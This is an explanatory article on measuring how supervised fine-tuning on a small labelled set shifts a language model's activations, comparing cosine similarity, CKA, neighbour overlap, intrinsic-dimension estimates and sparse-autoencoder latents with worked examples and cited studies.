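# How supervised fine-tuning on a small labelled set changes a pretrained model's internal representations

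## Pretrained representations, the zero-shot baseline and fine-tuning

A pretrained model is a neural network that has already been trained on a large, general collection of text or images. Fine-tuning trains the same network further on examples of one particular task. This changes the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it can also change the vectors that the network computes for each input. Those vectors hold much of what the network learned in pretraining. A small set of new examples covers only a fraction of the inputs the network could already handle, but training on it changes weights that the network uses for all of them.

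For example, a shop has 500 customer reviews of kitchen appliances that an employee has marked as positive or negative. The shop wants a language model to sort the thousands of reviews that will arrive next year.

### From text to activations

Current language models are mostly transformers, a type of network that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe step by step. The model splits the review into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block gathers information from the token's own position and earlier ones, and a feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector that came in. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective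 on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The vector $h_\ell$ is the token's activation at layer $\ell$. Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, has 26 layers, so a 40-token review produces 1,040 activations of 1,152 numbers each.

Most studies keep far fewer, often only the activation of the prompt's last token. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last has access to the whole text. Recording only that activation for each of the 500 reviews gives a table of 500 rows and 1,152 columns at each layer. This table is the representation of the reviews at that layer, and the distances, angles and clusters among its rows are its geometry. It helps to distinguish activations from representations, because every activation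 can change while their arrangement relative to one another stays the same. Ferrando and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably.

The last layer, which turns activations into predictions, is called the head. In a language model it multiplies the final activation by a matrix $W_U$ to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

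$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and LN normalises the activation to a standard scale. If the prompt ends by asking whether the review is positive or negative, the shop can compare the probabilities of the two answers.

The head's output reveals only part of what the model has computed. Lombardo and colleagues applied the head directly to the activations of earlier layers in two models with 32 billion parameters and recovered almost none of the eventual predictions before the last part of the network. After they trained a correction for each layer, the eventual prediction ranked first among about 100,000 tokens at about 20% of positions from the first layer on. Activations can therefore contain information that the head alone does not recover, which is one reason to examine them as well as the model's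 answers.

### General features and task labels

The idea that a network should find its own features is older than language models. *Representation Learning* (2012) began from the problem that the success of machine learning depended heavily on how engineers described the data, and designing those descriptions by hand took a great deal of labour. It describes a good representation as one that works well as input to a supervised predictor. Nozawa and Sato (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation and Theoretical Analysis for Representation Learning*, similarly describe the field as the automatic extraction of generic features from one dataset to solve another task.

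A language model is pretrained to predict the next token in ordinary text, so nobody has to label the text. The model can still learn features that track a customer's mood, because they help to predict how a review continues. Image-text models such as CLIP learn from pairs of images and captions. Training moves each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions.

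Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) replaces that broad pressure with a narrow one. Its data are pairs of an input $x_i$ and a desired output $y_i$, and its loss, as Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, gives it, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\ln$ is the natural logarithm, and $N$ is 500 for the shop. A review whose correct label gets a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one whose correct label gets 0.9 adds 0.11. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the total. The formula has no term for the activations or for text outside the 500 reviews, so any change in the activations, or in how the model handles other text, is a by-product of fitting the labels.

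The base model is the model that fine-tuning starts from, even if it has had other training since pretraining. Chopra, for example, started from a version of Gemma 3 1B that Google had already tuned to follow instructions.

### Four ways to use the model on a labelled task

The shop does not have to fine-tune at all. It has four main options, and they differ in what they leave alone.

| Method | Use of the 500 labels | Weights that change | Activations for a given review |
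|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Testing only | None | The baseline |
| Few-shot prompting | A few go into the prompt | None | Move while the examples are in the prompt |
| Linear probe | Train a new head | The new head only | Same as the baseline |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model | All or some | Can move for any input, with no examples in the prompt |

In zero-shot prompting, the model gets an instruction and the review, with no solved examples. *Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes the equivalent for CLIP. The user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and the model picks the description whose vector is most similar to the image's. The description vectors act as a classification head, so none has to be trained.

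The base model's zero-shot activations and answers are the baseline for measuring fine-tuning, but only for the prompt that produced them. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested the open model Qwen3.5-4B on the sentiment of financial news, a task close to the shop's. With identical weights, its macro-F1 was 63.5 in one prompt format and 73.1 in a plain multiple-choice format. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for each class, then averages over the classes. Activations depend on the prompt too. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) compared a model's activations for the same inputs under two different instructions and found that the gap between them grew almost steadily with depth. If the prompt and the weights change together, their effects can't be separated.

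Few-shot prompting puts solved examples in front of the review. The weights don't change, but the attention blocks carry information from the examples into the activations of the review's tokens. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found that such a prompt sets the task through a direction in activation space that is roughly a weighted sum of contributions from each example, with more weight on the informative and unambiguous ones. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) measured the difference between the average activations with and without examples. It also reports signs that the arrangement of the activations changed, not just their average.

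Examples in the prompt can change a model's representations a lot, even without training. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, multiple-choice questions on 57 school and university subjects. They clustered the model's activations and scored how well the clusters matched the subjects, where 0 is a chance match and 1 is a perfect one. Adding five examples to the prompt raised the best score from below 0.27 to 0.82. A difference from the zero-shot baseline therefore doesn't prove that a model has been trained. In a fair comparison, the base and fine-tuned models get the same prompt, without examples.

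To train a linear probe, the shop runs all 500 reviews through the base model, stores one activation vector for each, and trains a linear classifier on the stored vectors. The base model doesn't change, so the probe shows how well a linear classifier can predict the labels from the pretrained activations. Its weakness is the small number of labels. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (Qu, 2026) used embeddings (one vector per text) of up to 4,096 numbers and at first no more than ten or so labels per class. The probe did worse on the largest embedding model than on a smaller one, but more than 80% of that gap disappeared with 30 to 50 labels per class. A poor probe score on a tiny dataset can therefore mean that there were too few labels to find the right direction, even though the activations contain it.

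Fine-tuning uses the labels to update the layers below the head. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write the predictor as $f(x) = v^\top g_B(x)$, where $g_B$ is the network that produces the activation, $B$ is its weights and $v$ is the head. Linear probing trains $v$ and keeps $B$ at its pretrained value, while full fine-tuning trains both.

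Many people now use a form of fine-tuning with fewer trainable parameters, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer multiplies its input by $W + BA$. (This $B$ is not the $B$ in the predictor above.) If $W$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, $B$ is $d_{\text{out}} \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d_{\text{in}}$, where the rank $r$ is small, such as 8. For a 1,152 by 1,152 matrix, rank 8 means training 18,432 numbers instead of about 1.3 million. Although $W$ keeps its old values, the layer's output now includes $BA$ times its input, and every later layer receives the altered result.

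Fine-tuning on a set the size of the shop's can improve accuracy. Iqbal and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3.5-4B on 500 labels, with the frozen weights compressed to save memory. The adapted model beat the base model on all five of their text datasets, by 3.1 to 21.9 points. On financial news, though, they compared the two using the prompt format that had lowered the base model's score by almost ten points, so part of that gain came from learning to handle that format.

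### Three questions about a fine-tuned model

If test accuracy rises after the shop trains its adapter, the increase alone doesn't show how the model's internal representations changed. Llama 3 8B answered 65.1% of the test questions correctly with five examples in the prompt and 64.8% after fine-tuning on 1,439 examples, yet Doimo and colleagues found that its activations were arranged clearly differently in the two cases.

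How far did the activations move, and in which layers? The raw material for an answer is a subtraction. For each input $x$ and layer $\ell$, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, take

$$\mathcal{F}_\ell(x) = h_\ell^{\text{adapted}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{base}}(x)$$

The measured size of these differences depends heavily on the similarity measure. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. At layer 22, the cosine similarity between old and new activations, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.960. Chopra then rewrote both sets of activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and their similarity was 0.557. At layer 7, the two figures were 0.996 and 0.874. Both measures show more change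 at the later layer, but that change looks small only by the first measure.

Movement in the activations is also different from movement in the answers. The usual measure for answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same options:

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $P$ puts more weight on options that are unlikely under $Q$. If the base model gives a review a 0.6 chance of being positive and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.9, the divergence of the fine-tuned model from the base is 0.23. In the other direction it is 0.31, so a reported value is hard to interpret unless the order is given. KL divergence needs no labels, so the shop can compute it on any text. But it can miss internal changes, because later layers may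 cancel a shift in earlier ones.

After fine-tuning on 1,439 examples, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 94.8% of its training questions but only 64.8% of test questions from the same benchmark. The base model, given no examples, answered 62.1% of the test questions correctly. Most of the gain on the training questions did not carry over to new ones.

Test data are called in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different source. For the shop, next month's kitchen reviews are roughly in-distribution, and book reviews from another website are out-of-distribution. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with a linear probe on both kinds of data, using ten image benchmarks. Fine-tuning was more accurate in-distribution (85% to 83%) but less accurate out-of-distribution (59% to 66%). They attribute the lower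 out-of-distribution accuracy to feature distortion, in which training changes the activations along some directions and leaves others unchanged. The result depends on how much the new data differ from the training data. On one benchmark whose test images closely resembled the training images, fine-tuning was more accurate on both kinds of data.

The shop's labels cover only the new task, so testing on them can't show whether the model lost any abilities it had before fine-tuning. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026), fine-tuning on maths problems with whole-number answers raised a model's accuracy on such problems. Over the same training run, its accuracy fell on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

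Iqbal and colleagues also tested Nimble-9B, a LoRA adaptation of Qwen3.5-9B that its developer had trained on 2,676 synthetic examples of choosing from a list. On financial news, it scored 12 points lower than its base model. It recognised only 36% of the neutral sentences, down from 64%, but recognised more of the positive and negative ones than before. The model may still separate the three kinds of news but draw the boundaries between them differently, or it may no longer represent neutral news as well as it did, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

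## Comparing activations before and after training

To compare a fine-tuned model with its base model, the shop runs both on the same reviews, records their activations at the same layer and token, and measures the difference, called drift. The calculation takes minutes, but whether the result is meaningful depends on choices made beforehand and on knowing which changes each measure can't detect.

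### Setting up the comparison

Besides the zero-shot baseline, two others help to narrow down the cause of the drift. One is the base model with solved examples in its prompt, as in the study by Doimo and colleagues. The other is a model tuned only on the answer format. The shop could build one by training on prompts that already contain the answer ("This review is positive. Is it positive or negative?"), so that the model learns the format without learning to judge reviews.

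Training on shuffled labels can change a model's representations beyond what learning the format requires. In *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, Goerttler and Obermayer (2022) pretrained a small image network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, then fine-tuned copies on 5,000 further images with correct, partly random or fully random labels. The more random the labels were, the more the representation changed. With fully random labels, it ended up closer to the untrained network's representation than to the pretrained network's. A random-label run is therefore more useful as a reference point than as a control for learning the format, because it shows what a similarity score looks like when training has destroyed much of the pretrained structure.

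The inputs should be texts that weren't used in fine-tuning. The shop needs some from the task (held-out kitchen reviews), some from a shifted source (book reviews) and some unrelated to reviews, such as recipes or news. Drift on the kitchen reviews may be what the shop wanted, while drift on recipes is a side effect. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a simple routine of this sort, which runs 115 neutral prompts through the model at every checkpoint, averages their activations, and divides the change by the length of the base model's average activation. Averaging first makes the record compact, but it can hide drift, because the average doesn't change if the activations for half of the prompts move one way and the rest move equally far the opposite way.

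Both activations must come from the same token. For a classification prompt, the natural choice is the last token before the answer. Averaging over all tokens can dilute a change that happens only at that token. The special token that many models place before every text is also worth leaving out. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that tokens of this kind can have activations of abnormal length. They made up less than 1% of the total but caused errors large enough to distort much of the analysis.

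Researchers should compare each layer of the base model with the same layer of the fine-tuned model, for example layer 10 with layer 10. They should also choose the layers in advance or report all of them, because picking the most striking layer afterwards inflates the result. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show this inflation in studies that search every pair of layers in two models for the best match. The more pairs researchers search, the higher the best score rises by chance alone.

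Training methods should also be compared at similar accuracy. If full fine-tuning has reached 90% on held-out reviews and LoRA has reached 80%, the larger drift under full fine-tuning may only reflect that the model has learned more. Saving checkpoints during training lets the shop compare both methods at, say, 85%. With 100 held-out reviews, the standard error of an 85% score is about 3.6 points, so matching more closely than that is of little use.

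Finally, training has a random element, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. Repeating the run with different random seeds shows how much drift that element produces. Suppose each run moves an activation by a shared amount plus a random part that averages to zero and is independent of the other runs. Then

$$(\text{shared movement})^2 \approx D_{\text{base}}^2 - \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{seeds}}^2$$

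where $D_{\text{base}}$ is the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the base model to a fine-tuned one, and $D_{\text{seeds}}$ is the same distance between two fine-tuned runs. If these are 10 and 8, the shared movement is about 8.2. If they are 10 and 14, it is only about 1.4, and almost all of the drift is noise. Goerttler and Obermayer ran every experiment with five seeds. Many studies of language models have only one.

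### What prompt length does by itself

A 2026 study of few-shot prompting shows how badly a comparison can go wrong if the prompt changes. A prompt with solved examples differs from a zero-shot prompt in content, but it is also much longer. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, separated the two effects in 12 open models that sorted 204 Ukrainian news texts into seven topics. The few-shot prompts were five to eight times as long as the zero-shot ones. For each text, Ovcharov took the activation at the position where the model gives its answer and measured the shift as one minus the cosine similarity to the zero-shot activation. A third set of prompts replaced the examples with random tokens of the same length. Subtraction then gives

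$$\text{content shift} = \text{shift}_{\text{few-shot}} - \text{shift}_{\text{random text}}$$

In Llama 3.3 70B, the few-shot prompt shifted the activations by 0.319, but random text shifted them by 0.252, or 79% as much. In Granite 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.610 and 0.087, so random text reproduced only 14% of the shift. Across the 12 models the share ran from 11% to 79%. (The abstract gives 40% to 79%, which doesn't fit the figures for the individual models.)

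The control also changed the conclusion. Across the ten models that gave valid answers, the total shift was almost unrelated to how much the examples improved accuracy (a correlation of 0.20), while the content shift had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the improvement. The second result is fragile, since it falls to 0.50 without Granite. Subtracting the control is also only a rough correction, though much better than none, because random tokens differ from real examples in more than meaning (they lack grammar, for instance) and cosine distances don't add up like lengths along a line.

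Ovcharov changed prompts, not weights, but the lesson also applies to fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned model gets a longer system prompt or a new chat template and the base model doesn't, the extra tokens will cause some of the measured drift. When a few-shot baseline makes identical prompts impossible, a random-text prompt of the same length shows how much of the difference to discount.

### Distance and cosine similarity

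From here on, $x_i$ is the base model's activation for input $i$ and $y_i$ is the fine-tuned model's, for $n$ inputs and $d$ numbers per activation. The plainest measure is the Euclidean distance between them:

$$D_i = \lVert y_i - x_i \rVert$$

The distance between an input's activations before and after training reflects every kind of movement, but it also depends on the scale of the activations. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) reports that activations grew longer from layer to layer in the three language models it examined, so the same proportional change gives a larger distance in a later layer. Dividing the distance by the activation's length, $\lVert x_i \rVert$, corrects for this.

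Cosine similarity compares directions and takes no account of length:

$$\cos(x_i, y_i) = \frac{x_i \cdot y_i}{\lVert x_i \rVert\,\lVert y_i \rVert}$$

An activation can change more than a cosine near 1 suggests. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ have the same length, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos}$ times that length. A cosine of 0.996 means the activation moved by 9% of its length, and a cosine of 0.96 means it moved by 28%.

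A raw cosine can also be high because all activations share a large common part. Suppose the average activation is $(10, 0, 0)$ in both models, and fine-tuning changes the activation for one input from $(10, 1, 0)$ to $(10, 0, 1)$. The raw cosine is $100/101$, or about 0.99. Subtracting the average leaves only what distinguishes this input from the others, which is $(0, 1, 0)$ before fine-tuning and $(0, 0, 1)$ after, and the cosine between these vectors is 0.

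Activations for different prompts can have a large component in common. Schulte and Rügamer compared last-token activations for different prompts within the same model and found an average cosine of around 0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but around 0.8 in Pythia 6.9B. In Pythia, a cosine of 0.8 between base and fine-tuned activations would mean that they are no more alike than activations for two different prompts typically are. A study that reports raw cosines should also report the average cosine between different prompts in its own model.

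The mean-centred version subtracts the average activation before taking the cosine:

$$\cos_{\text{centred}}(x_i, y_i) = \cos(x_i - \bar{x},\; y_i - \bar{y})$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages for the two models. Subtracting each model's own average removes any shift shared by all inputs. If that shift matters, the shop can subtract $\bar{x}$ from both instead, or report the length of $\bar{y} - \bar{x}$ separately.

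### CKA and neighbour overlap

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the inputs lie relative to one another. Put the centred activations of the base model in the rows of a matrix $X$ and those of the fine-tuned model in the rows of $Y$. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) gives the linear version as

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

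where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The same number comes from listing the inner product of every pair of inputs in each model and taking the cosine between the two lists. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotating all the activations together doesn't affect it, and neither does multiplying them all by the same factor, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) sets out. Centring removes any shift of the whole cloud of points, a property that *Contravariance Theory* (2026) also notes.

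Neighbour overlap looks only at which inputs lie closest together. If $N_k^X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs nearest to input $i$ in the base model, and $N_k^Y(i)$ is the same for the fine-tuned model, then

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^X(i) \cap N_k^Y(i)|}{k}$$

This measure ignores how far apart the neighbours are. Two clusters can move ten times further from each other without changing it.

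A small example with four base activations, at $(\pm 0.9, \pm 1)$, shows how the measures give different results. The first coordinate is positive for positive reviews and negative for negative ones. Points that differ only in the first coordinate are 1.8 apart, and points that differ only in the second are 2.0 apart, so each review's nearest neighbour has the opposite label. The example uses three separate changes to these points: rotating them by 90 degrees, tripling the first coordinate while cutting the second to a third, and adding 3 to the first coordinate.

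| Change | Distance moved | Average raw cosine | Average centred cosine | CKA | Neighbour overlap ($k=1$) | Accuracy of the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 90 degrees | 1.90 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Stretch and squeeze | 1.92 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0 | 100% |
| Shift by 3 | 3.00 | 0.27 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

For the stretch, the first coordinate contributes $4 \times 0.9 \times 2.7 = 9.72$ to $X^\top Y$ and the second contributes $4 \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 1.33$. The numerator is $9.72^2 + 1.33^2 \approx 96.3$, the denominator is $5.15 \times 29.16 \approx 150.1$, and the result is 0.64. Every nearest neighbour has changed, because points with the same label are now 0.67 apart and points with different labels are 5.4 apart.

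The rotation and the stretch move each point almost equally far, but only the stretch changes how the points are arranged relative to each other. The stretch also helps the task, because it triples the gap between the labels. The last column applies the base model's rule that a positive first coordinate means a positive review. This rule still works after the stretch but fails after the rotation and the shift, even though both have a perfect CKA. A newly trained linear probe would classify all four points correctly in every case. A high CKA is therefore evidence that the relations between inputs have been preserved, but it doesn't guarantee that the old head will still classify the activations correctly. Nor does a low CKA show that the change was harmful.

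CKA also needs many inputs. Gröger and colleagues show that even unrelated activations score above zero, and that this chance level grows with $d/n$. For Gaussian activations with equal variance in every direction, it is about $d/(n+d)$. For Gemma 3 1B, where $d = 1{,}152$, that gives 0.92 with 100 reviews and 0.10 with 10,000. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance level, but a CKA of 0.95 from 100 inputs could still be close to chance. The chance level of neighbour overlap is only $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.10 for ten neighbours among 100 reviews, regardless of the model's width.

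To find the chance level for real data, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that each base activation is paired with the activation for a random other input, and recompute the score many times. They take a high percentile of the shuffled scores as the new zero and rescale the scores above it so that 1 stays at 1. If the new zero is 0.92, a linear rescaling turns 0.95 into 0.38. In a fine-tuning study the two models are expected to be related, so a score above the shuffled ones is unsurprising. The shuffled scores give the lower reference point, and comparing runs of the same training with different seeds gives the upper one. If two such runs score 0.97 against each other, a score of 0.96 against the base model is no sign of a systematic change.

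The number of inputs also affects stability. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared image models on growing subsets of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Most versions of CKA stabilised at ten images per class, or 10,000 in all, but a version that gives most weight to nearby points needed more. Hybrid measures also exist. *RL's Razor* (2025), for example, computes CKA only over pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models.

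Despite these limits, CKA has detected similarity that other measures missed. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a 2019 test in which CKA matched corresponding layers across networks with the same design but different random seeds, while several other common measures failed to do so.

### Intrinsic dimension

Although each activation consists of many numbers, the activations for a set of reviews may lie near a curved surface that needs far fewer coordinates. Their number is the intrinsic dimension. A common estimator works from the distances $T_1(x), T_2(x), \dots$ between a point $x$ and its nearest neighbours, in order:

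$$\hat{d}(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \ln \frac{T_k(x)}{T_j(x)}\right]^{-1}$$

The analyst then averages over all points. The estimate is large in a high-dimensional space because a point has many neighbours at nearly the same distance, so the ratios are close to 1. With $k = 2$, neighbour distances of 10 and 10.7 give an estimate of 14.8.

The estimate doesn't depend on rotation, shift, overall scale or which inputs are neighbours, so two completely different arrangements can have the same estimated dimension. A more serious problem is that the estimate can change when the dimension doesn't. If both distances in the example grow by 5, to 15 and 15.7, the estimate rises to 21.9 even though no coordinate was added.

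Schulte and Rügamer found that something like this happens in real networks. They proved that the true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next in standard architectures, because each layer can stretch distances only by a limited factor. Yet the estimates rise through the early layers of Llama, Mistral and Pythia, as they do in image networks, because near and far neighbours move apart by similar amounts in those layers, which pushes the ratios towards 1. For language models, the true dimension is zero, because their inputs are sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary and so the activations are separate points rather than a continuous surface. The estimators also give values far below the true dimension when it is high, and the error grows as the dimension increases.

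This doesn't make the estimates useless for comparing a base model with a fine-tuned one, but it does rule out the obvious reading. If the estimate at layer 20 falls from 15 to 10 after training, the ratios of neighbour distances have changed. It doesn't follow that the model now describes reviews with five fewer properties. Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates rise and fall with a simpler quantity, the entropy of the variance:

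$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of the total variance along the $j$-th principal direction, and $e^H$ is roughly the number of directions that carry the variance. In the four-point example, the stretch reduces $e^H$ from 1.99 to 1.08. The points still occupy two dimensions, but nearly all of the variation is now along one of them. Schulte and Rügamer recommend reporting entropy alongside any estimate of dimension.

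### Sparse autoencoders and Chopra's study

None of these measures shows what has changed in terms a person could name. A sparse autoencoder attempts this with its dictionary of directions. The entries are called latents, and researchers label them by looking at the texts that activate them. The encoder first scores every latent, then sets most of the scores to zero, and the decoder adds up the remaining directions:

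$$s = W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z_j = \begin{cases} s_j & \text{if } s_j > \theta_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}, \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training makes $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to the activation $h$ while keeping few latents active. The rule in the middle is the JumpReLU function from *Jumping Ahead* (2024). It leaves scores above a threshold $\theta_j$ unchanged and sets scores below it to zero. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a large set of such autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, explains that training sets a separate threshold for each latent.

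Chopra used the successor set, Gemma Scope 2, in May 2026 to compare four fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B with the model they came from. Three copies trained on 2,000 examples each: MultiNLI (the sentence-pair task described earlier), GSM8K (school maths problems) and WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests). The fourth trained on only 50 examples of calling software tools. Training updated all the weights. Chopra measured the cosine similarity at three layers, both for the raw activations and for the latents $z$, averaging over all tokens of 100 held-out texts per task (13 for tool calling). The autoencoders came from the original model and stayed fixed. With the largest dictionary, of 262,144 latents, the final figures were these:

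| Task | Training examples | Raw cosine at layers 7, 13, 22 | Autoencoder cosine at layers 7, 13, 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 2,000 | 0.996, 0.992, 0.960 | 0.874, 0.830, 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 2,000 | 0.996, 0.993, 0.968 | 0.894, 0.909, 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 2,000 | 0.998, 0.996, 0.980 | 0.898, 0.883, 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 50 | 0.999, 0.995, 0.976 | 0.949, 0.957, 0.873 |

(The paper's introduction gives 0.509 instead of 0.557.) Chopra concludes that the activations change little on the surface but a lot in meaning. The raw activations change more than that suggests, since a cosine of 0.960 corresponds to a move of about 28% of the activation's length. The cosines were also computed without mean-centring, so a large component shared across activations may be raising them.

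Much of the raw drift happened early in training. On MultiNLI, the raw cosine at layer 22 fell to 0.971 over the first 400 examples, almost three quarters of its total drop. The autoencoder cosine had fallen to 0.740 by then and kept dropping.

The run with 50 examples is closest to the shop's situation. At layer 22, it moved the raw activations slightly more than training on 2,000 refusal examples did, but much less by the autoencoder's measure. A few dozen examples can therefore produce measurable drift. These figures can't show how drift grows with training set size, because the runs also differ in their tasks and test texts.

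Chopra then looked at the directions of the drift. With the average drift subtracted, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the remaining variance at layer 7, depending on the task, but only 17% to 33% at layer 22. To see what these directions meant, Chopra moved 500 of the original model's activations a typical distance along each one and recorded which latents switched on or off. A language model sorted the labels of the most affected latents into seven groups. After training on MultiNLI, which involves no programming, four of the ten latents listed for layer 22 concerned code.

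The evidence that training on refusals acts mainly on early layers is weaker than it looks. It consists of 30 switched latents at layer 7 against 10 at layer 22. But the method lists ten latents for each statistically unusual direction, and there were three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, so the counts depend on the number of unusual directions, not the amount of change. Refusal training changed layer 22 more than layer 7 by both cosines, as the other tasks did.

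### Whether thresholds exaggerate small moves

The gap between 0.960 and 0.557 could mean that fine-tuning rewrote much of what the model represents, but it could also come from the thresholds. For example, if two latents both have a threshold of 1, and their scores are 1.02 and 0.98 before training and 0.98 and 1.02 afterwards, the cosine between the two pairs of scores is 0.999. Applying the threshold changes the pairs to $(1.02, 0)$ and $(0, 1.02)$, which have a cosine of 0.

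Autoencoders react strongly to modest changes in the text. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested several families of autoencoder, including the one Chopra used, by comparing phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel" and looking only at the latents active on the noun. In deep layers, adding one adjective switched off about half of them. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, about 80% of the lost latents that had been detectable earlier in the network had scores near zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative scores. They had fallen below the activation threshold without being actively suppressed. But an adjective changes the meaning, and the paper doesn't report how far the raw activations moved in these pairs, so the result can't be converted directly into an error bar for Chopra's figures.

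Clearer evidence about borderline latents comes from another design, the TopK autoencoder, which has no fixed thresholds and keeps the $k$ highest-scoring latents for each input. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts and checked which latents stayed active in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Under a paraphrase, 94.1% of the active latents closest to the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. Because the paraphrases kept the meaning, the loss of a borderline latent is weak evidence of a change in what the model represents.

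Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), however, infer in *Feature Drift* that chat training changes when existing latents activate, and doesn't need new ones. They applied TopK autoencoders from six base models to the chat versions of those models. The autoencoders reconstructed chat activations only 7% to 9% worse overall, so their dictionaries still fitted. But on the 13% to 17% of tokens whose base and chat activations had a cosine below 0.9, each base model and its chat version shared only 10% to 50% of their active latents.

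A good fit rules out the explanation that the old dictionary doesn't suit the new model, but threshold effects remain possible. When Huang and colleagues let more latents be active at once, from 32 to 128, reconstruction improved, but the share of rare latents that survived a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well and still have an unstable list of active latents. The fit may also be worst where Chopra found the most change, since *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports that base-model autoencoders worked on a fine-tuned diffusion language model at every tested layer except the deepest. Training one dictionary on both models avoids that mismatch but not the sparsity problem. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) address this problem for jointly trained dictionaries in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

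Some of the changed latents do matter to the task. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), fine-tuning on maths problems changed a small subset of latents much more than the rest. Zeroing that subset quickly destroyed the model's performance on maths, while zeroing random latents had little effect. But most latents are inactive on any given text, so zeroing random ones may change nothing. A fairer control would be to zero latents that are just as active on maths but didn't change.

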